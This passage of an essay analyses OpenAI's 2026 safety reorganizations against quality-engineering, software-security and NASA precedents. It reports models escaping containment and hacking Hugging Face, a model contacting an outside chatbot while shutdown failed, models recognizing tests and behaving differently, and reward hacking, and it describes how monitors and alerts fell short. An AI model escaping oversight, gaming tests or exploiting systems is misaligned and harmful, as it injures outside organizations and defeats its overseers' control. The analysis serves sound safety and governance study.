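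OpenAI's merger of July 2026 comes closer. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety and reports to him. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him for the time being. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

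He also said in his memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. The faster pace supports arguments on both sides. When launches come quickly, a review just before launch leaves less time to change anything, so safety staff need to start earlier. But a faster schedule also gives the people responsible for it more reason to settle doubts in favor of release.

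The merger may have changed less than it seemed to. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, citing The Information, reports that Altman, the chief executive, had given up direct oversight of safety earlier in the year, leaving it under Chen. Security went to the company's president, Greg Brockman.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects. Neither makes clear whether anyone still does the work that crosses subjects, such as comparing a cyber risk with a biological one or deciding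 which tests get scarce staff. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now works only on AI that improves itself.

Elon Musk's xAI went furthest, at least in words. In February 2026, with its former safety team gone, Musk called safety teams powerless and fake and said that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). Some safety teams may indeed be ceremonial, existing to reassure outsiders, but getting rid of them does not make anybody else do the work. Feigenbaum warned that everybody's job can become nobody's. Toyota gave every worker a cord to pull and a team leader who came at once, and Musk did not describe anything similar. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Musk, adds that Musk did not answer claims that staff put changes straight into the live product.

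The table traces the four parts of each duty. Several entries are inferences from reporting lines.

| Event | Task | Accountability | Release authority | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, 2024 | Moved to the research division | Moved to research managers | The team had no known veto | Other teams continued some of the research |
| Mission Alignment disbanded, 2026 | Staff joined other teams | No known successor | The team had no known veto | No known successor |
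| Safety and research merged, July 2026 | Stayed with safety teams | Moved to Glaese, under Chen | Stayed with company leaders | Stayed with safety teams |
| Preparedness work divided, July 2026 | Went to leaders for each subject | Jain, according to OpenAI | Stayed with company leaders | Unclear for work that crosses subjects |
| Musk's description of xAI | Everyone | Everyone | Unknown | Unknown |

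The merger hardly changed who had authority over releases, because OpenAI's safety specialists never formally had it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Critics who say the merger reduced safety staff's leverage must therefore mean informal influence, which is real but much harder to trace.

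### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and that it had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. The immediate damage was limited, but OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

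OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that it saw models escaping from the test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said that no extra precautions followed (Business Standard, 2026, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, carrying a New York Times report). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

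This exchange is the most direct evidence so far for the premise that people responsible for the schedule resolve doubts in favor of release, but it is only one exchange. Executives at a company this size receive many warnings, and nobody outside it knows how many they acted on or how many turned out to be wrong.

The warnings and the May escapes came before the July merger and before OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work, so the popular explanation that these changes caused the incident cannot be right. Earlier changes might have contributed, for example if a Superalignment researcher would have insisted on better monitoring, but no public evidence connects a missed warning to a dissolved team.

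Accountability may extend beyond the company's management. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit controlling OpenAI's safety decisions must answer for how it handled the incident, because OpenAI made commitments about such decisions to state attorneys general when it restructured.

### Slower training and new rules

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

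The new defenses soon failed to contain a research model, which contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment on September 20. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

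On September 28 the company published guidelines under which staff should document a run's safety before starting or continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the idea from aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details:

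- The documents cover how training discourages misbehavior, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the run.
- A second person writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
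- The senior leader in charge of the run answers directly for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take safety into account.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The guidelines separate the four parts of the duty unusually clearly. They make the training side accountable and give a small group of leaders the authority to stop a run. Giving each reviewer a veto is a much stronger check than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But Deming's five inspectors signed for a part that only the first had examined, and busy executives could likewise sign off on a long document that only one of them had read.

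The reviewers are not very independent either, because two of the three named posts are held by people who lead the research. If the July reporting lines still hold, the head of safety reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, so she might have to veto a run that her manager's manager wants.

The rule on alerts also has a gap, because it pauses a run only if nobody acknowledges the alert. On September 20 somebody acknowledged it within three minutes, so the rule would have let that run continue. By November OpenAI had stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes training in isolated environments, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research systems are also supposed to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but that limit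 does not include the time people spend deciding whether to give the instruction.

The September guidelines also call for monitoring that reliably catches the known kinds of misbehavior. Staff are supposed to keep tamper-proof records of what models do in every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and internal deployment, so that investigators can trace an incident afterward. By late October OpenAI was resuming its most advanced training, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

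Specialists did much of the work behind these changes, and OpenAI fired three of them around the start of October. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their roles in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the safety cases program. All three deny leaking to the press, and Korbak says in his defense that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders during the investigation. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, OpenAI lost people who knew how its newest safety technique was supposed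 to work.

### Outside assessors inside the company

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have provisionally agreed on another such assessment. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

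Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,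 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The objection about messages is more serious than it sounds. Staff reportedly used such messages to discuss the sycophantic 2025 update while the formal tests looked good, so an assessor who saw only the test results would probably have approved the update.

Of the four parts, the assessors share the testing and investigating. They can publish criticism, which puts pressure on the people who are accountable, but they have no authority to stop a run.

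### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that OpenAI and its two main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all have policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate. All three also say they intend to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer", whereas Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred responses to internal councils. Both rivals have also had named teams for alignment research, and Leike joined Anthropic's after he left OpenAI. This doesn't show how much alignment work their training teams do every day.

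Other companies' models have escaped too. Anthropic admitted that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked three organizations, and 杨 reports similar disclosures by Google and Meta. So the way OpenAI is organized probably doesn't fully explain its troubles. OpenAI has reported the most incidents, but a company that monitors more closely or discloses more freely will report more of them, much as Microsoft's count of security bulletins depended on how hard outsiders looked. A fair comparison would require all the companies to monitor and report in the same way.

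### What integration can offer

The Hugging Face incident is also one of the better arguments for integration. OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security matter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later traced the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team can strengthen containment but cannot change what training rewards, just as Deming objected that inspection does not fix the process that produces defects.

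Several of the remedies in the September guidelines are also changes to training. Staff are supposed to review the training data, adjust the programs that grade answers, and use AI agents to find and repair exercises in which a model can score well by cheating. A separate department could recommend these changes, but it would need the training team's knowledge to find the faulty exercises and the team's cooperation to fix them.

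Less division between teams might have helped earlier too. If Intelligibberish's account is right, safety and security answered to different executives in the spring of 2026, and models escaping from a test environment are a problem for both. A needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material caused similar confusion at the university that Huising studied. Experts had worried in 2024 that a separate superalignment team would set itself against other researchers, whereas sharing a manager and a deadline would at least require the two groups to talk to each other.

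Influence earlier in development is harder to demonstrate. Chen wanted safety staff to shape a model from the start. Checking whether they do would require finding models that OpenAI trained differently, or did not train, because safety staff objected early. Such cases would leave little public trace even if they were common. The merger has also caused problems that are not evidence for or against the principle of integrating safety into mainstream engineering. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* relays a report that the alignment teams were in a messy reorganization when the company discovered the escapes.

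### How the predictions have fared

**The prediction that quickly checkable tasks will move fully to training teams is untested.** Learning from human feedback has become an ordinary part of training, and automatic checks on training data seem to be going the same way. But a check has moved fully only if the training team is also responsible for it and keeps it current, and the companies do not publish who does that.

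The evidence so far supports the prediction that specialists keep standards, adversarial testing and investigations. Safety staff helped lead the safety cases program and worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and leaders for particular dangers still report to the head of safety. A growing share of the specialists work for other organizations, as most companies' penetration testers do. This evidence covers only a few months, and the October dismissals show that some of these functions depend on only a few people.

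The evidence so far weakly supports the prediction that release authority lapses unless it is agreed in advance. The two employees who warned about monitoring had no agreed rule to appeal to, and the tests went on. When Astra approached a threshold that OpenAI had defined beforehand, the company slowed down. But that decision, made in August, followed a public scandal that might have led to a pause even without a threshold. Competition is another reason to settle terms early. OpenAI has since proposed that all the leading companies agree to show their safeguards work before they pass shared limits, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact limits open.

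**The prediction that measured work crowds out unmeasured work is untested.** The release schedule plainly took priority over monitoring in the exchange over the two employees' warnings. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and wants the rigor of a nuclear plant, resigned in October, complaining that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). But a company can favor speed because its leaders want to win, whatever it measures. The prediction is about what happens when a duty passes to people with numerical targets, and nobody has compared the same safety work before and after such a transfer. OpenAI now includes safety in performance reviews, so it will have to choose what to count.

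**The prediction that documents outlast practice has been contradicted so far.** A practice is more than ceremony if it changes an expensive decision, and the Preparedness Framework appears to have done so in August, weeks after OpenAI divided the work of the team most closely associated with it. But Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not answer when Fortune (2026) asked whether they had. The framework requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, not just before release. If Johnson is right, the framework described a protection that was missing when it was needed. The September guidelines are too new to judge, since control charts and quality manuals took years to become empty formalities.

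**The prediction that a public failure brings recentralization is supported for authority, but not for daily work.** Within ten weeks of disclosing the incident, OpenAI had given a few senior leaders a veto over training runs and was opening safety cases to its board's safety committee. OpenAI presented its pauses and new safeguards as a response to the incidents, so the timing is more than a coincidence. But it spread out daily safety work, dividing the Preparedness team's subjects among separate leaders inside a merged research and safety organization. After its 2023 failure, Microsoft similarly tightened supervision from the top and left the work to engineers.

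## Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

The argument from precedent holds only if alignment work resembles quality and security work in the ways that made their transfer to production teams succeed. OpenAI's reorganizations are too recent to show whether it does, so for now the better test is to compare the work itself.

Many differences between the fields don't affect the argument, because a difference weakens it only if it makes a training team less able to do the work than a separate team. Some of the six differences below make alignment harder for everyone, including specialists, and one favors the training team.

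### Faults that nobody reports

A company that wrongly dismisses most of its inspectors finds out when customers return the goods. Microsoft heard about many of the security flaws in its software from outside researchers. Production teams learned from this feedback what they had missed, and managers learned when a transfer of quality or security work to those teams had gone wrong.

A person who receives a misaligned answer may not know that anything is wrong with it, and may even be pleased. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and the March 2025 version was already sycophantic but didn't cause the outcry that the April version did. Suppose a model quietly cuts a corner in one of every 1,000 research tasks, users notice one in 20 of these cases, and a tenth of those who notice complain to the company. A million tasks would include 1,000 such cases and produce five complaints. If those 1,000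 tasks had crashed instead, nearly every user would have noticed, and the company would have received about 100 complaints.

Intruders hide too, as those who used Microsoft's stolen signing key did. Security teams learned not to wait for complaints, so they keep logs, write alerts and pay outsiders to attack their products. AI companies can do the same, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the research model that contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026. But somebody has to decide what should trigger an alert, and a training team that receives five complaints in a million tasks has little reason to look for a new kind of fault. This difference favors having some people whose only job is to search for such faults.

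### Tests that the product can recognize

Deming's inspection rules assume that an item behaves the same way during a test as it will in use. A weld is equally strong whether or not an inspector is watching, but language models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Later that year Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure is a minimum for how often it recognized the test, since a model can do so without mentioning it. Both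 models are now old. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warned that models keep getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognizes, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehavior in 0.2% of trials, so they will need about 1,500 trials instead of 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognizes every test, they will never see it, however many trials they run.

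Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI companies can similarly build tests from records of real use and monitor models after deployment. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI company can unintentionally train a model that recognizes tests.

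This problem hampers a specialist's tests as much as a training team's. But a model has more chances to learn what a test looks like if the training team practices it on the same kinds of exercises later used to judge it, so someone outside the team should keep at least some of the tests.

### Repairs that spread

A programmer who fixes a bug usually changes a few lines, can read what they do, and can rerun the tests for whatever depends on them. A fix can break something else, for example by freeing memory that another part of the program still needs, but engineers have spent decades learning how to divide programs so that changing one part doesn't affect the others. Retraining a model, by contrast, adjusts numbers that affect everything it does.

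In an extreme case, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterward the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had picked the questions, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. OpenAI's problem with flattery was a milder case, in which a new training signal based on users' ratings weakened another that had been limiting sycophancy.

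A company can sometimes correct a model's behavior without retraining it, by changing its standing instructions or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI did both to stop its model's flattery. A company can also rerun a large set of tests after every change, as Brian Harry's group at Microsoft did, although such tests only cover behavior that somebody thought to test.

Of the six differences, this one favors the training team. A separate department can ask for a model that flatters users less, but the training team is the first to find out what else that change makes worse, and it can look for a way to avoid that.

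### Techniques that are still being invented

The techniques that mainstream engineers successfully adopted from specialists were mostly ones that already worked. Shewhart had invented the control chart about 25 years before Deming taught it in Japan. Microsoft's developers took over scanners that specialists had already built, but most of the developers did badly when the company asked them to attack software as an intruder would, which still depended more on skill than on a set procedure.

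Alignment lacks an agreed definition. Robinson thinks the industry has failed to define it, let alone master it. Josh Marshall, a political journalist who distrusts both AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers, similarly calls the idea "wildly under-articulated" in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He wonders whether alignment is possible at all, partly because human values are so hard to define. Marshall is not a specialist, but his complaint is a fair objection to handing alignment to a production team, which would lack the clear purpose a factory worker has when using a control chart.

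Written thresholds have not ended the arguments either. People still dispute how to interpret them, whereas nobody has this kind of dispute over whether a point lies outside Shewhart's limits. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. A model meets it if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought that the models in the Hugging Face incident qualified. But he conceded that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI could argue that it requires graver flaws than those the models had used. In February 2026 outside experts had accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards on another model, GPT-5.3-Codex,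 and the company replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods.

People who favor integration can reply that techniques mature through use. In 2002 Microsoft's security trainers knew barely more than the developers they taught, and learning from human feedback became routine because companies used it in products. This reply is good for methods that give quick results, but less convincing for research that may produce nothing for a year, such as work on whether a model is hiding its abilities. A team with a release date will drop that work first. The News International reports that Robinson also wants a new science for keeping autonomous AI under control, which a company cannot transfer because it doesn't exist yet.

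### Safety work that also improves the product

Training teams need no persuading to adopt safety methods that make a model more useful to customers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how far the field's safety tests measure general ability. They compared dozens of language models' scores on these tests with a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which means that capability accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in each safety score. A company could therefore improve its results on such tests, and advertise progress on safety, just by making its models more capable. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored worse on safety because they knew more that could help somebody build a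 weapon.

The study's models mostly answered single questions, while those of 2026 work as agents for hours, so the same correlations may no longer hold. Later evidence is also mixed. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o, the less capable model it replaced. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they could hack so well.

Two hypothetical methods show why the overlap matters for absorption. Each delays a release by 10 days. The first also improves the model enough that the training team considers it worth a 15-day delay, so the team adopts it unprompted. The second does nothing for customers but prevents enough harm to outsiders to justify a 40-day delay. The second method is more valuable, but a team responsible for the product will leave it out unless somebody insists.

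Deming could promise factories that better quality would lower their costs, so they had a commercial reason to follow most of his advice. That reason is weaker for much of security, because customers seldom notice a flaw that nobody has exploited. Security is therefore the closer precedent for the parts of alignment that customers don't notice. Microsoft's product teams took up the security lifecycle because the chief executive made it mandatory.

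Safety methods that customers also like still count as safety methods and are easy to keep, so the overlap isn't a bad thing. The danger is judging the whole transfer by the methods that moved easily.

### Failures that no recall can undo

Carmakers can recall cars and Microsoft can patch Windows, so both could learn from failures after release. OpenAI has applied the same approach to AI under the name "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also objects that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. If an AI system helped somebody release a biological weapon, recalling or patching the system would not stop the disease.

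Deming's inspection rule covers part of this problem, since it calls for checking everything when an escaped defect is costly enough. But a check that misses half of the defects leaves half of the expected damage, which is still too much when the damage could be catastrophic. A company in this position needs several checks that fail for different reasons.

Security and quality engineering also had irreversible failures. The theft of emails from the State Department, for example, cannot be undone. Most of a model's failures, such as a needless refusal or a wrong line of code, are easy to correct afterward. Severity therefore sets apart only a small class of AI failures, not alignment work as a whole.

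OpenAI denies that it depends on trial and error. In Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a spokesperson says that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its model Astra in the week of Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That was an expensive decision and counts in OpenAI's favor. Still, a check before launch comes too late for some of the failures that worry Robinson most, such as the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing.

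### Robinson's case for nuclear-style redundancy

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework. His argument is about the company's procedures, which he knows better than its algorithms. He is not a programmer, and his team explained to outsiders what the models could do and what might go wrong. He considers his former colleagues clever, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He attributes their mistakes to how quickly and flexibly they work, and he expects such mistakes to continue because people always make some. He therefore thinks AI companies should copy nuclear plants and aviation, which use layers of safeguards and careful planning so that a single human error can't lead to disaster. Constantin reports that Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this but other people do.

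Layered safeguards provide less protection when they can fail together, as Deming's five inspectors did. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous event in 10, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if a shared cause, such as a deadline that leads everyone to skip a step, disables all three in 1% of cases, the combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times higher.

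A training team could run several safeguards itself, so redundancy alone does not require a separate department. But safeguards that share a manager, a budget and a release date can all fail for the same reason. Robinson's argument therefore becomes an argument for independence, and the space shuttle is a better documented precedent for that than his own examples.

### What the Columbia investigators wanted from NASA

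The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the external fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

NASA's arrangement looked much like the one the argument from precedent recommends. Headquarters set safety policy, and each program's managers were responsible for safety and organized it as they saw fit. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, which sounds like Toyota's cord. But the board found that safety staff had said little. The shuttle program paid for the safety staff who oversaw it and decided how much oversight to buy. One official held four roles at different levels of NASA and had to give an independent assessment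 of his own activities.

NASA had even borrowed from factory quality management. To align its inspections with ISO 9000, the shuttle program moved from comprehensive "oversight" to more limited "insight" and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. The board objected that the standard came from industrial settings very different from the shuttle's. It listed the cuts among many signs of weakened checks but did not say they caused the accident. The case is therefore a reason for caution about applying a precedent in a more dangerous field, but it doesn't prove that doing so caused harm.

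Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's launch, engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers had decided that the strike was harmless long before anyone had analyzed it, so they saw no need for the pictures.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would write the technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Of the four parts of a duty, the shuttle program would have kept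 the task of building and flying the shuttle, while the new body would have taken over upkeep of the standards and a share of release authority.

The board took its models from elsewhere in government. One was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Even in this famously strict program, the ships' crews operate the reactors day to day, within limits that an independent division sets. By the same calculation that applies to a clean test record, the program's record rules out an accident rate above roughly one in 1,800 reactor-years. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from independence rather than from training, money and unusually careful people.

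A second model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the US Air Force's rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches Aerospace had verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credited the checks, but military and commercial launches also differed in their rockets and budgets. The shuttle had lost only two of its 113 flights (1.8%) under a safety organization that the board considered broken, so raw failure rates are evidently a poor guide to how well an organization is structured.

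### Objections to the nuclear and space precedents

Independent checking on this scale is expensive. The Aerospace Corporation employed about 3,200 people, 2,200 of them technical staff. Leading AI companies could afford this, but they would find it harder to recruit enough people who understand the newest models and are willing to check others' work on them. A smaller body would depend on the training team for its facts. The board had seen this at NASA, where safety staff could either approve the program's decisions or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information.

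The Navy's approach is also slow, as Robinson acknowledges when he calls for "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). An AI company has several competitors that will launch first if it waits, whereas the Navy's reactor program has none. Slowness is therefore a strong objection to one company adopting the approach alone, but a weak one to a rule that binds them all. According to Talking Points Memo, Robinson wants government regulation, although he thinks new rules won't be enough by themselves.

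Extra layers can cause new problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against blind faith in redundant warning systems, because each one makes an organization more complicated and the complications interact in unplanned ways. Three monitors that each raise false alarms could leave an AI company's staff less alert than one good monitor would.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that nuclear engineers know what they are guarding against. The Navy's submarine safety program could write clear, achievable requirements because engineers understood flooding. An independent authority for AI would have to enforce standards that nobody yet knows how to write, and might end up only checking documents.

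The foam strikes are a partial answer. NASA did not understand that hazard well either, but the board still thought independence would help, because someone without a launch date to meet would have asked why foam kept hitting the shuttle. An organization doesn't need a mature science to decide that an event is abnormal and that work should stop until someone explains it. When OpenAI's models first escaped from their test environment in May 2026, an authority whose job was to decide what counts as an anomaly would have had a chance to halt the evaluation.

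NASA's later experience suggests that expectations for such reforms should be modest. An independent group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, btw.media reports. The shuttle Discovery made that flight in July 2005 and shed a large piece of foam from another part of the tank, so the reforms had not removed the hazard. But NASA then stopped flying and redesigned the tank again instead of treating the foam loss as routine.

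### Which parts of AI safety still fit

Each precedent suits some kinds of safety work better than others. The entries below are judgments based on the six differences.

| Part of AI safety | Nearest precedent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating test environments and controlling access | Software security | Well. Engineers can state exactly what a model may reach. |
| Catching frequent, mild faults such as needless refusals | Developers' own tests at Microsoft | Well. Results come quickly, and the company can reverse a bad change. |
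| Trying to draw harmful answers out of a model | Penetration testing | Partly. The attackers are similar, but repairs can spread. |
| Judging whether a model has a dangerous ability | Independent launch verification | Partly. A separate judge helps, but the thresholds are less exact. |
| Deciding whether to continue a risky training run | NASA's proposed technical authority | Partly. Independence helps, but the hazards are poorly understood. |
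| Finding out whether a model is hiding its aims | None | Poorly. There is no finished technique to hand over. |

Work can move up this table. If researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden aims, a training team could run it on every new model, as long as someone else kept a version of it that the team never trained on.

The comparison with security engineering fits best where the worst public failure so far began. Nolan reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its software. Security engineers have decades of experience planning for flaws they haven't found yet.
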